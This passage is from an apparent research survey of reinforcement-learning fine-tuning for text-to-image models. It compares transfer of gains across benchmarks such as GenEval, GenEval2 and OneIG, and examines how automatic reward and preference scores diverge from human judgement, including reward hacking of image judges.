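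*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) used GenEval2 to test models tuned on the original GenEval. GenEval2's prompts combine more objects, counts and attributes than GenEval's. Wang and Ying generated 128 images per prompt and computed the expected score of the best of N images. The selection is ideal because the best image is the one with the highest test score.

| Model | GenEval | GenEval2, 1 image | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
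|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.180 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| *Flow-GRPO*, with guidance | 0.95 | 0.235 | 0.441 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
| *GRPO-Guard*, with guidance | 0.95 | 0.240 | 0.428 | 0.545 | 0.644 |
| Base, no guidance | 0.23 | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.481 | 0.606 |
| *DiffusionNFT*, no guidance | 0.95 | 0.183 | 0.358 | 0.468 | 0.561 |

A model that scores almost perfectly on GenEval is only a little better than the base model on GenEval2. *DiffusionNFT* scores 0.183, practically the same as the untuned model with guidance. Wang and Ying also sorted the prompts by number of elements and found that single images improved considerably on prompts with three or four elements but hardly at all on those with nine or ten.

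With many attempts, the base model overtakes every tuned model in the table. To see how that can happen, suppose the tuned model always scores 0.5 on a prompt, while the base model scores 0.9 on one image in ten and 0.2 on the rest. The base model averages 0.27, well below 0.5. With eight attempts, it has a 57% chance of at least one good image, so its best image averages 0.60. Wang and Ying express this as

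A_N = ∫ ΔQ(u) N u^(N−1) du

where u runs from 0 for the worst images to 1 for the best, and ΔQ(u) is the tuned model's lead at that rank. With one image, every rank counts equally. At N = 128, half the weight falls on the top 0.5% of images. Tuning had improved the typical image and lost some of the rare good ones.

This seems to contradict Zhang and Liu, who found that 128 base images could not match one tuned image on position. The difference is in the prompts. On GenEval's two-object position prompts, the tuned model had learned to do something the base model almost never did. On GenEval2, the best of only four base images (0.337) scores higher than a single tuned image.

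The pattern also depends on the reward. Models tuned on a text reward stayed ahead of the base model on TextInVision, a harder set of text prompts, but their lead shrank with more attempts. Models tuned on PickScore kept roughly the same lead on PartiPrompts, as measured by HPSv2, however many images they made. PickScore and HPSv2 are both CLIP-based models of human preference, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated scores would be.

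Wang and Ying's remedy, QUPO, bases an image's advantage on how much it raises the expected best score in a random subset of the group, rather than on how it compares with the group's average. It combines the results for several subset sizes. The model trained with QUPO reached only 0.88 on GenEval, but on GenEval2 it scored 0.229 with one image and 0.700 with 128, ahead of the base model in both cases. On ConceptMix, another benchmark of combined concepts, QUPO's best of 128 scored 0.856, compared with 0.854 for the base model and 0.823 for *Flow-GRPO*.

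### Several rewards, tested on free-form prompts

Ping and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to this question. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2-klein on GenEval2 template prompts, once with the GenEval2 score as the only reward and once with CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 added. They normalised the four rewards separately, as in GDPO, and weighted them equally. They tested each model on GenEval2's official prompts and on free-form prompts from the PickScore collection.

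Ping and colleagues designed the experiment to test *Flow-DPPO*, their replacement for clipping. In the formula given earlier for *GRPO-Guard*, the logarithm of a move's probability ratio has a bias term and a noise term. The bias is −D, where D is the KL divergence between the old and new bell curves, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(2D). If D is 0.02, the logarithm averages −0.02 but typically varies by 0.2 in either direction, so clipping reacts mostly to noise. *Flow-DPPO* computes D exactly and blocks an update only if D exceeds a threshold and the update would move the model further from the old one. When Ping and colleagues blocked all updates above the threshold, including those that would bring the model back, training collapsed.

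The tables give both configurations for every algorithm, except that Ping and colleagues report no single-reward *DiffusionNFT* run on FLUX.2-klein. Flow-CPS is a version of *Flow-GRPO* that adds noise in a different way, and the last row combines that sampler with *Flow-DPPO*. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Algorithm | GenEval2, one reward | GenEval2, four rewards | PickScore on free-form prompts, one reward | PickScore on free-form prompts, four rewards |
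|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 19.99 | 19.99 |
| *Flow-GRPO* | 56.6 | 39.9 | 19.33 | 22.07 |
| Flow-CPS | 74.8 | 44.6 | 19.94 | 22.08 |
| *GRPO-Guard* | 85.8 | 47.8 | 19.94 | 22.32 |
| *DiffusionNFT* | 64.5 | 42.5 | 20.24 | 22.52 |
| *Flow-DPPO* | 78.9 | 48.1 | 20.45 | 22.58 |
| *Flow-DPPO* with CPS | 84.1 | 51.6 | 20.50 | 22.51 |

For FLUX.2-klein:

| Algorithm | GenEval2, one reward | GenEval2, four rewards | PickScore on free-form prompts, one reward | PickScore on free-form prompts, four rewards |
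|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.4 | 25.4 | 20.05 | 20.05 |
| *Flow-GRPO* | 84.5 | 46.8 | 20.84 | 22.62 |
| Flow-CPS | 82.7 | 47.1 | 21.15 | 22.85 |
| *GRPO-Guard* | 82.8 | 49.0 | 18.45 | 21.99 |
| *DiffusionNFT* | – | 47.3 | – | 22.47 |
| *Flow-DPPO* | 85.1 | 57.7 | 21.27 | 22.90 |
| *Flow-DPPO* with CPS | 92.6 | 55.2 | 20.79 | 22.97 |

Adding three rewards greatly lowered every algorithm's GenEval2 score. For *Flow-GRPO* on FLUX.2-klein, the score fell from 84.5 with one reward to 46.8 with four. The four-reward models still beat their base models by 21 to 39 points, and their preference scores rose on both sets of prompts.

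Better algorithms raise the four-reward score but don't reliably shrink the gap. On FLUX.2-klein, *Flow-DPPO* narrowed it from 37.7 points to 27.4, while the version with CPS left it at 37.4. On Stable Diffusion, plain *Flow-GRPO* has the smallest gap, 16.7 points, mainly because its single-reward score was so low. Each figure comes from one training run, and some runs look fragile. *Flow-GRPO*'s single-reward score on FLUX.2-klein was 84.5 without guidance but 54.6 with it.

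Correct composition and visual appeal do not necessarily conflict. With equal weights, the GenEval2 reward supplies only a quarter of the total advantage, and the other three are general scores that can easily push the model in the same direction. GenEval also fell in *MARBLE*'s run with fixed equal weights. Ping and colleagues report no run that gives GenEval2 more weight. They did find that adding a mild KL penalty to a four-reward FLUX.2-klein run raised its final GenEval2 score without lowering any other reward, so at least the run without the penalty had not reached the Pareto frontier.

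The same table shows how much of each gain survives a change of prompts, because three of the scores appear on both sets. In *Flow-GRPO*'s four-reward run on Stable Diffusion, PickScore rose by 4.09 on template prompts and by 2.08 on free-form ones. Here is the range over all twelve four-reward runs:

| Score | Gain on free-form prompts as a share of the gain on template prompts |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 65–80% |
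| PickScore | 45–61% |
| CLIP | 16–36% |

The gains in appearance, measured by HPSv2 and PickScore, seem to have held up much better on unfamiliar prompts than the gains in matching the prompt, measured by CLIP. The comparison is rough, because a score may have more room to rise on one set of prompts than on the other.

The preference gains may also look large partly because the base model's score was low. Ping and colleagues report a PickScore of 19.99 for it, while Liu and colleagues measured 21.72 for the same model with guidance on their PickScore test prompts. Ping and colleagues may have run it without guidance, as its low GenEval2 score in their paper also suggests. If so, guidance alone would have produced much of the rise to about 22. This is a guess, since the prompt sets may differ.

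Training only for object composition did little for general appeal and sometimes reduced it. With GenEval2 as the only reward, free-form PickScore fell in four of the eleven runs on these two models, and the largest rise was 1.22. Tuning FLUX.1-dev on GenEval2 alone raised its GenEval2 score from 23.3 to about 90, but its free-form PickScore, which started at 21.91, ended between 21.03 and 21.98.

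### Long, Chinese and knowledge-heavy prompts

Wan and colleagues found that the gains from tuning FUDOKI showed almost no transfer to DPG-Bench, which tests models on long descriptions. FUDOKI scored 77.95 before tuning, 77.86 after tuning on GenEval and 78.77 after tuning on PickScore. They suggest this is because DPG-Bench's prompts are longer and more complex than those in training.

*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) tests that idea more directly, by changing the training prompts while keeping the reward, method and number of training samples fixed. Training on GenEval-style prompts lowered the DPG-Bench score. The paper calls this expected, since DPG-Bench's prompts are about four times as long and contain thousands of different nouns. Training on general captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock lowered the score on WISE, whose prompts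 require background knowledge, to below that of the untuned model. Prompts written to target the model's weaknesses gave the best overall results.

Larger systems tuned on broader prompts show small, mixed changes. *SeFi-Image* (2026) reports a 5-billion-parameter model's scores on OneIG, a broad benchmark with English and Chinese versions, before and after reinforcement learning.

| OneIG score | English, before | After | Chinese, before | After |
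|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.811 | 0.806 |
| Text | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.972 |
| Reasoning | 0.311 | 0.324 | 0.265 | 0.267 |
| Diversity | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| Overall | 0.554 | 0.561 | 0.534 | 0.538 |

The text gain and a slight loss in the match to the prompt appear in both languages. The score on a separate test of long text passages rose from 0.967 to 0.978. All these differences are small enough that a second training run might change some of them.

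Diversity rose slightly here, but *APT* (2026) reports that it fell markedly on OneIG for two other models, Lens and Mage-Flow, after reinforcement learning. The drop was sometimes large enough to bring the average score below the base model's, even though text, reasoning and the match to the prompt all improved. An overall score can therefore hide gains in some abilities and losses in others.

Two other papers offer weaker evidence. *PromptEcho* (2026) tunes Qwen-Image with a reward from a vision-language model and shows six examples in which the tuned model follows a long description more closely, but hand-picked examples can't establish how often that happens. *OmniGen2* (2025) tunes one model in stages on image editing, GenEval and a third task, and tests it on OneIG and on an editing benchmark. The chosen order has the best match to the prompt on OneIG, 0.829 against 0.816 to 0.824 for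 the alternatives, but a version tuned on only the first two tasks scores higher on two of the editing measures. This contradicts the paper's claim that the chosen order beats the alternatives on every measure.

### Why some gains transfer

Zhang and Liu start from the fact that one network generates the images for every prompt. To a first approximation, a training step on one prompt changes the probability of a good image for another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the dot product is 0.8, and training on the first prompt helps the second. If the second gradient is instead (0, 1), the dot product is 0, and training on the first prompt has no effect on the second.

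Prompts that fail for the same reason should have similar gradients. Words like "left of" have little effect on the base model's images, whatever the objects are, so correcting this for a cup and a bench should also help with a dog and a chair. Other failures are specific to a single phrase. The base model draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which GenEval's detector counts as a teddy bear and marks wrong, and training on other prompts didn't change that. This explanation fits the results well, but Zhang and Liu did not measure the gradients.

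If this is right, breadth of training matters because it covers more kinds of failure, and adding more prompts of the same kind should help less. The counting results fit this explanation, since the score on new prompts rose from 0.55 to 0.94 after training on only 160 different prompts. *Lens* (2026), Microsoft's report on a 3.8-billion-parameter image model, gives the cleanest test of breadth. The team tuned the same base model for 180 steps on either all 8,406 prompts or a subset. Using only a quarter of the prompts lowered the GenEval score from 0.930 to 0.916. Leaving out the prompts that asked for text lowered the average score on CVTG, a benchmark of pictures with several pieces of text, from 0.869 to 0.832. Removing one kind of prompt lowered the score more than removing three quarters of all prompts, though the two comparisons use different benchmarks.

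*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) calls the choice of training prompts "an open problem". Gains from a narrow set of prompts can carry over to other kinds. In the four-reward runs of Ping and colleagues, the training prompts were all short templates, yet preference scores rose on free-form prompts.

An inaccurate reward is another possible cause of failure. Training never computes the reward on the unfamiliar prompts, so errors there can't affect it directly, but behavior learned from errors on the training prompts can carry over. Zhang and Liu also tested a GenEval-tuned model trained without the KL penalty. It drew the purple bear as an animal and passed the detector every time, but it also gave every image the same pale background. None of these papers varies only the accuracy of the reward while keeping the prompts and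 the algorithm fixed, so this explanation remains the least tested.

There is better evidence for drift from the base model. Zhang and Liu found that the model trained without the KL penalty got clearly worse on ten of the 553 prompts, while the model trained with it got clearly worse on one. For the prompt "a white sandwich", the base model succeeded 28% of the time, the model trained with the penalty 84%, and the model trained without it 3%.

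Ping and colleagues measured drift as the KL divergence from the base model. The table covers the three algorithms that share *Flow-GRPO*'s sampler. It shows drift in thousandths and PickScore on the free-form prompts.

| Base model | Algorithm | Drift, one reward | PickScore | Drift, four rewards | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | *Flow-DPPO* | 0.17 | 21.27 | 0.49 | 22.90 |
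| FLUX.2-klein | *Flow-GRPO* | 0.77 | 20.84 | 0.79 | 22.62 |
| FLUX.2-klein | *GRPO-Guard* | 1.07 | 18.45 | 1.01 | 21.99 |
| Stable Diffusion | *Flow-DPPO* | 1.16 | 20.45 | 2.49 | 22.58 |
| Stable Diffusion | *GRPO-Guard* | 2.05 | 19.94 | 3.33 | 22.32 |
| Stable Diffusion | *Flow-GRPO* | 2.34 | 19.33 | 3.81 | 22.07 |

For each base model and set of rewards, the algorithm that drifted less scored higher on the unfamiliar prompts. The same is true of the two algorithms that use the CPS sampler. With so few algorithms, low drift may be a sign of steadier training rather than the cause of the better scores.

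The direction of the drift matters as well as its size. On Stable Diffusion, every model trained on four rewards moved further from the base model than the one trained with the same algorithm on a single reward, and scored higher on the free-form prompts. The four rewards included PickScore, so training had moved these models towards what the test measures.

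## Whether the scores measure what they are taken to measure

Almost all the gains described above are in automatic scores. Researchers usually check such a score against human judgement once, on images from the generators available at the time. The agreement can break down later because newer generators make images unlike those in the check, and because reward-tuning favours whatever scores well, including images that the score wrongly rates highly.

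### How GenEval went out of date

Ghosh and colleagues checked GenEval in 2023 against 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. Two generators made 800 of the images, and the other 400 were web pictures that CLIP had matched to the prompts. GenEval's results matched the annotators' judgments of whether an image was correct 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where the annotators were unanimous, GenEval's match rate was 91%. CLIPScore, with the best cut-off for each task, reached 80% overall but was 22 points below GenEval on counting. GenEval's known weaknesses were objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and simple drawings such as clip art.

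In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the check on eight generators released over about three years. Three annotators judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations. The table gives the results for the original prompts, in per cent.

| Generator | GenEval score | Images people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
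| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were accurate to within about three points for the two oldest generators, which were released before the benchmark. Its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points too low, and it ranked that model third, while people ranked the model first. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift.

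The benchmark kept using the same detector as the generators' images changed. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show a dining table from above with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew a dining table, the detector labelled it a bench. This drift between the detector and the images also hid that the benchmark had become too easy. When a language model had expanded the prompts beforehand, people judged at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest generators to be correct.

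A 2026 audit in *EPIC* also suggests that GenEval rejects many correct images. GenEval had marked 227 of the method's images wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) to be right. GPT-5.5 is also a model, and it checked only rejected images, so the audit can't show how often GenEval accepts bad ones. But the human study suggests a similar figure. With expanded prompts, GenEval rejected 17.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures and people rejected 3.3%, so people must have accepted at least about 82% of the pictures that GenEval rejected (14.6 of the 17.9 percentage points).

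Some of the GenEval gain from reward-tuning may come from drawing objects in a way the detector recognises. GenEval scores Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 7 points lower than people do. If the same were true of the Medium version, people would score the base model at 0.70 instead of 0.63. If they agreed with the tuned model's 0.95, the real gain would be 0.25 instead of 0.32. Zhang and Liu's purple bear is an example, since one tuned model passed by drawing an animal instead of an arguably correct toy. The human study covers none of the GenEval-tuned models described above, so the size of the effect is unknown.

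### How GenEval2 scores an image

GenEval2 is Kamath and colleagues' replacement. It has 800 template prompts with three to ten requirements each, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Half of its 40 objects come from outside COCO. As described earlier, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities p that a vision-language model, here Qwen3-VL-8B, gives to the correct answers:

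score = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The score is the geometric mean of the answers' probabilities, so a single failure lowers it less in a longer prompt. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10 give a score of 0.46, compared with an ordinary average of 0.69. Nine answers at 0.99 and one at 0.10 give a score of 0.79, although a person would call both pictures wrong.

The score is therefore higher than the share of pictures that people find fully correct:

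| Generator | GenEval2 score | Images people judged fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 23.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 | 31.0 |

The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is 13.6 points, nearly as large as GenEval's error but in the opposite direction. The highest GenEval2 score in Ping and colleagues' experiments, 92.6, does not mean that 92.6% of the pictures were right.

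The score is better at ranking images. When one image that people judged correct and one that they judged wrong are picked at random, the correct one gets the higher GenEval2 score 94.5% of the time. For VQAScore, which is based on a single question about the whole prompt, it is 92.4%. Both figures pool easy and hard prompts, so part of the success comes from telling short prompts from long ones. Reward-tuning compares images made for the same prompt, which is probably a harder test.

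Kamath and colleagues also tested the new scoring method for drift, using three versions of the Qwen vision-language model released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each version's scores matched human judgments well for generators older than that version, and less well for newer ones. Splitting the prompt into separate questions reduced the decline. They warn that GenEval2 may still drift as generators change further.

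### When the benchmark becomes the reward

The check on GenEval2 used images from generators that nobody had trained against its judge. If the judge wrongly passes one bad picture in twenty, that hardly matters when comparing ordinary generators. But if those pictures share a feature, such as a tangle of overlapping flamingos that the judge always counts as seven, training on the score makes that feature more common, and the error rate measured beforehand no longer applies. Ping and colleagues trained on this score, and their sample pictures from FLUX.1-dev show that image quality can decline even as composition improves.

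A system can exploit the judge's errors without any change to the generator. In *Look Back to Move Forward*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a planning model that decides whether to make a new picture or edit an earlier one. Its reward is the number of requirements passed plus a quarter of the geometric mean. The system also scores every picture as it works and submits the one with the highest geometric mean. With Qwen-Image-2512 as the generator, the system reaches 84.3 on GenEval2, while the best human-judged result in Kamath and colleagues' study was 35.8%, for an earlier Qwen-Image. Correcting errors one at a time should produce real improvements, and the system also outperforms competing systems on the original GenEval, which uses a detector. However, choosing the highest of several scores also favours pictures that the judge mistakenly scored too high, so the 84.3 probably overstates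 the improvement.

Keeping the test separate from the training reward is a simple precaution. *DeFlowCritic* (2026), which tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a learned reward model, trains on GenEval prompts and keeps GenEval2 for testing, so neither the reward model nor the generator is trained on it. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains on half of GenEval2's prompts and tests on the other half. It also adds a second judge from a different model family, because its training uses a larger model from the same family as the official judge.

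Their experiments reveal a gap that a second judge using the same questions can't close. Training uses no numerical reward. Instead, a vision-language model, the critic, examines a faulty image and rewrites the prompt, and the generator learns from the rewritten version. The critic corrects the error but often adds details of its own. For example, when an image showed three monkeys instead of four, the rewritten prompt specified four monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. With its default instructions, the critic added an unrequested setting or lighting in 59% to 74% of its rewrites.

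When Li and colleagues told the critic to put a sunset in every scene, two existing training methods produced sunsets in more than 82% of the test images. GenEval2 tests only for things in the prompt, so an unrequested sunset doesn't lower the score. With the default critic, one of these methods raised Qwen-Image-2512's GenEval2 score by 7 points, although both tended to replace plain backgrounds with scenery. The method Li and colleagues propose compares two versions of the rewrite, for example one with the right number of monkeys and one with the wrong number, and trains only on the difference. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it kept sunsets below 4% of images under the sunset instruction and raised the GenEval2 score by 11.1 points with the default critic.

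A picture can also get a high preference score despite unwanted additions. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture from a model tuned on HPSv3, for a prompt about a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The model added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. One picture can't show how common this is. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) penalizes additions separately during training, alongside its rewards for preference and requested content.

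### Preference scores and strong guidance

As the scale of classifier-free guidance rises, colours become more saturated and some preference scores increase as well. *Guidance Matters*, published in February 2026, gives an example in which Stable Diffusion XL generates an astronaut riding a horse at four guidance scales. The HPSv2 score rises from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, even though the picture has begun to deteriorate.

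The paper's main experiment tests eight methods proposed as improvements on ordinary guidance. For each method, it calculates an effective guidance scale, the scale at which ordinary guidance has a similar effect. At every denoising step, it splits the method's change to the network's output into a part along the ordinary guidance direction and a perpendicular part. If the guidance direction is (1, 0) and the method changes the output by (8, 2), the effective scale at that step is 8. The method's overall scale is the average over all steps.

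The next table shows how often four of the methods beat ordinary guidance on 3,200 prompts. "Default" means ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5, and "matched" means ordinary guidance at each method's effective scale.

| Method | HPSv2, default | HPSv2, matched | PickScore, default | PickScore, matched | Aesthetic Score, default | Aesthetic Score, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 91% | 72% | 70% | 65% | 59% | 67% |
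| CFG++ | 83% | 66% | 51% | 43% | 44% | 48% |
| SAG | 80% | 64% | 55% | 50% | 61% | 64% |
| TDG | 67% | 47% | 55% | 50% | 42% | 47% |

All four methods lose 16 to 20 points on HPSv2 when they are compared against matched guidance. The researchers also built a decoy, TDG, to exploit HPSv2's bias. TDG blanks out random words in the prompt and steers generation away from this weaker version. On HPSv2, it beats default guidance two times out of three but loses slightly to matched guidance.

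PickScore seems less biased. Its win rates drop by only 5 to 9 points here, and by even less on 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The paper exempts PickScore from the bias in one place but counts it among the biased scores in another. Aesthetic Score shows the opposite tendency and usually rates the high-guidance images lower.

A preference score should reward vivid colours only as far as people like them, but HPSv2 keeps rewarding them beyond that point. The paper's evidence that strong guidance makes images worse consists of example pictures and FID, an older measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Controlled human ratings at each guidance scale would be better evidence.

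A small rise in a reward-tuned model's HPS may therefore reflect only stronger colour. The rise in the astronaut example is 1.15 points, or about 0.012 on the 0-to-1 scale used for HPSv2.1 in the earlier tables. The PickScore specialist gained 0.037 on HPSv2.1 and *MARBLE* gained 0.076, both measured against the base model with guidance. Those gains look too large for a guidance effect alone, but the comparison is rough because the astronaut example uses one prompt, a different generator and an older version of HPS. Tuning can also push colours further than guidance does.

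GenEval scores also rise with guidance, up to a point. Stable Diffusion XL's score rose from 55.8% at the default guidance scale to 59.6% at 14.1, then fell to 56.5% at 16.1. This gain may be genuine, because guidance is meant to make the picture follow the prompt.

Aesthetic Score can fail to detect garish colour caused by tuning. It rose slightly in the *Pref-GRPO* run that ended in oversaturated images, even though stronger guidance, another source of garish colour, doesn't inflate it.

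Another option is to change how the preference model is trained. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes between images from more than 100 generators. During training, the code randomly changes each image's brightness, contrast and saturation, so that these properties become less reliable clues to which image won. This should weaken the model's bias toward vivid pictures but probably won't remove it, because the votes still reflect people's real liking for them.

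### Equal scores, different pictures

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, give some of the clearest evidence that equal scores can hide large differences. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO and with their own method, Adv-GRPO, and asked people to compare the results on aesthetics, match to the prompt and image quality (coherent structure and a lack of artifacts). The last column gives the share of comparisons that Adv-GRPO won.

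| Reward for Adv-GRPO | Reward for *Flow-GRPO* | Adv-GRPO's score | *Flow-GRPO*'s score | People preferred Adv-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | OCR accuracy 0.91 | OCR accuracy 0.91 | 85.3% on aesthetics |
| PickScore | PickScore | PickScore 22.78 | PickScore 22.82 | 70.0% on quality |
| DINO | PickScore | PickScore 21.90 | PickScore 22.82 | 93.5% on quality |

In the first row, both models spell equally well, which is all OCR accuracy is meant to measure. The third row casts more doubt on PickScore. DINO is an image-recognition network, trained here to distinguish the tuned model's images from high-quality reference images. The model tuned with it scored 0.92 points lower on PickScore. If PickScore predicted preferences accurately, people would prefer the *Flow-GRPO* image about 71% of the time, but they overwhelmingly chose the other one on quality. Overall preference is broader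 than quality, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other, but a developer who relied on PickScore would have picked the model with more visible faults.

People also rated *Flow-GRPO*'s images lower in quality than the untuned model's, whether the tuning used the text reward or PickScore. Tuning on PickScore had raised that score from 21.70 to 22.82.

*Flow-GRPO* has been run under better conditions than these. The runs in the table apparently had no KL penalty, since Mao and colleagues separately report a version with one, which reached only 0.80 on the text task. Liu and colleagues had reached 0.92 with a penalty and kept most other scores intact, though on a different base model and with longer training. Adv-GRPO also had the advantage of reference images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, and its reward for the text task included similarity to those images. The study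 is therefore better evidence about what the scores measure than about which method is superior.

The paper gives two different sizes for the human study. The main text describes 12 experts making 12,000 judgements over ten comparisons, or 1,200 per comparison. An appendix describes 300 annotations, which would be 30 per comparison. Even with 30 annotations, a preference of 85% is very unlikely to arise by chance, but 70% would be borderline.

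Scores can also change a lot without people noticing a difference. *EPIC* more than doubled the GenEval2 score of FLUX.2-Klein-9B by correcting its images. In a blinded test on DrawBench, 25 volunteers compared the corrected images with the uncorrected ones and with those of three other methods. Each of the 800 pairs received three ratings for quality and three for match to the prompt. The volunteers preferred *EPIC*'s images to the uncorrected ones 51% of the time on quality and 54% on match, counting ties as half. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DrawBench's prompts are freer than GenEval2's, so the GenEval2 gain may still be real, but it didn't lead to a clear improvement on ordinary requests.

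The same test also casts doubt on HPSv3. *EPIC* scored 10.61 on it and T2I-Copilot, one of the other methods, scored 8.14. That gap of 2.47 compares with 0.40 between *EPIC* and the uncorrected images, yet people showed no significant preference between *EPIC* and T2I-Copilot on either question.

### Checking a judge on tuned models

Newer evaluators are designed to cover more of what people notice. *DynEval* (2026) scores image quality and fit to the prompt together, and targets faults that existing evaluators miss or score inconsistently. That should help with pictures in which the right objects are present but badly drawn, which many current rewards don't penalise. *WeGenBench* (2026) is a diagnostic benchmark that covers several dimensions of performance. It is meant to help developers improve their models, so someone may well train on its scores.

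An evaluator that agrees with people about images from ordinary generators may still misjudge images from reward-tuned ones. A direct test would use the evaluator as the reward, save the model at regular intervals, and have people rate images from each saved version without knowing which version made them. If the evaluator's score keeps rising after the human ratings level off or fall, the score has stopped measuring quality. Repeating the test with a different reward would show whether the evaluator also fails when it is used only as a held-out metric.

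One warning sign of reward hacking requires no new ratings. Mao and colleagues score the tuned model's images alongside reference images from a clearly better generator. If the tuned model's images score higher on average, they suspect reward hacking and retrain the reward model to prefer the references. By that standard, their own runs were never entirely safe from reward hacking, because the tuned model's images outscored the references throughout training.
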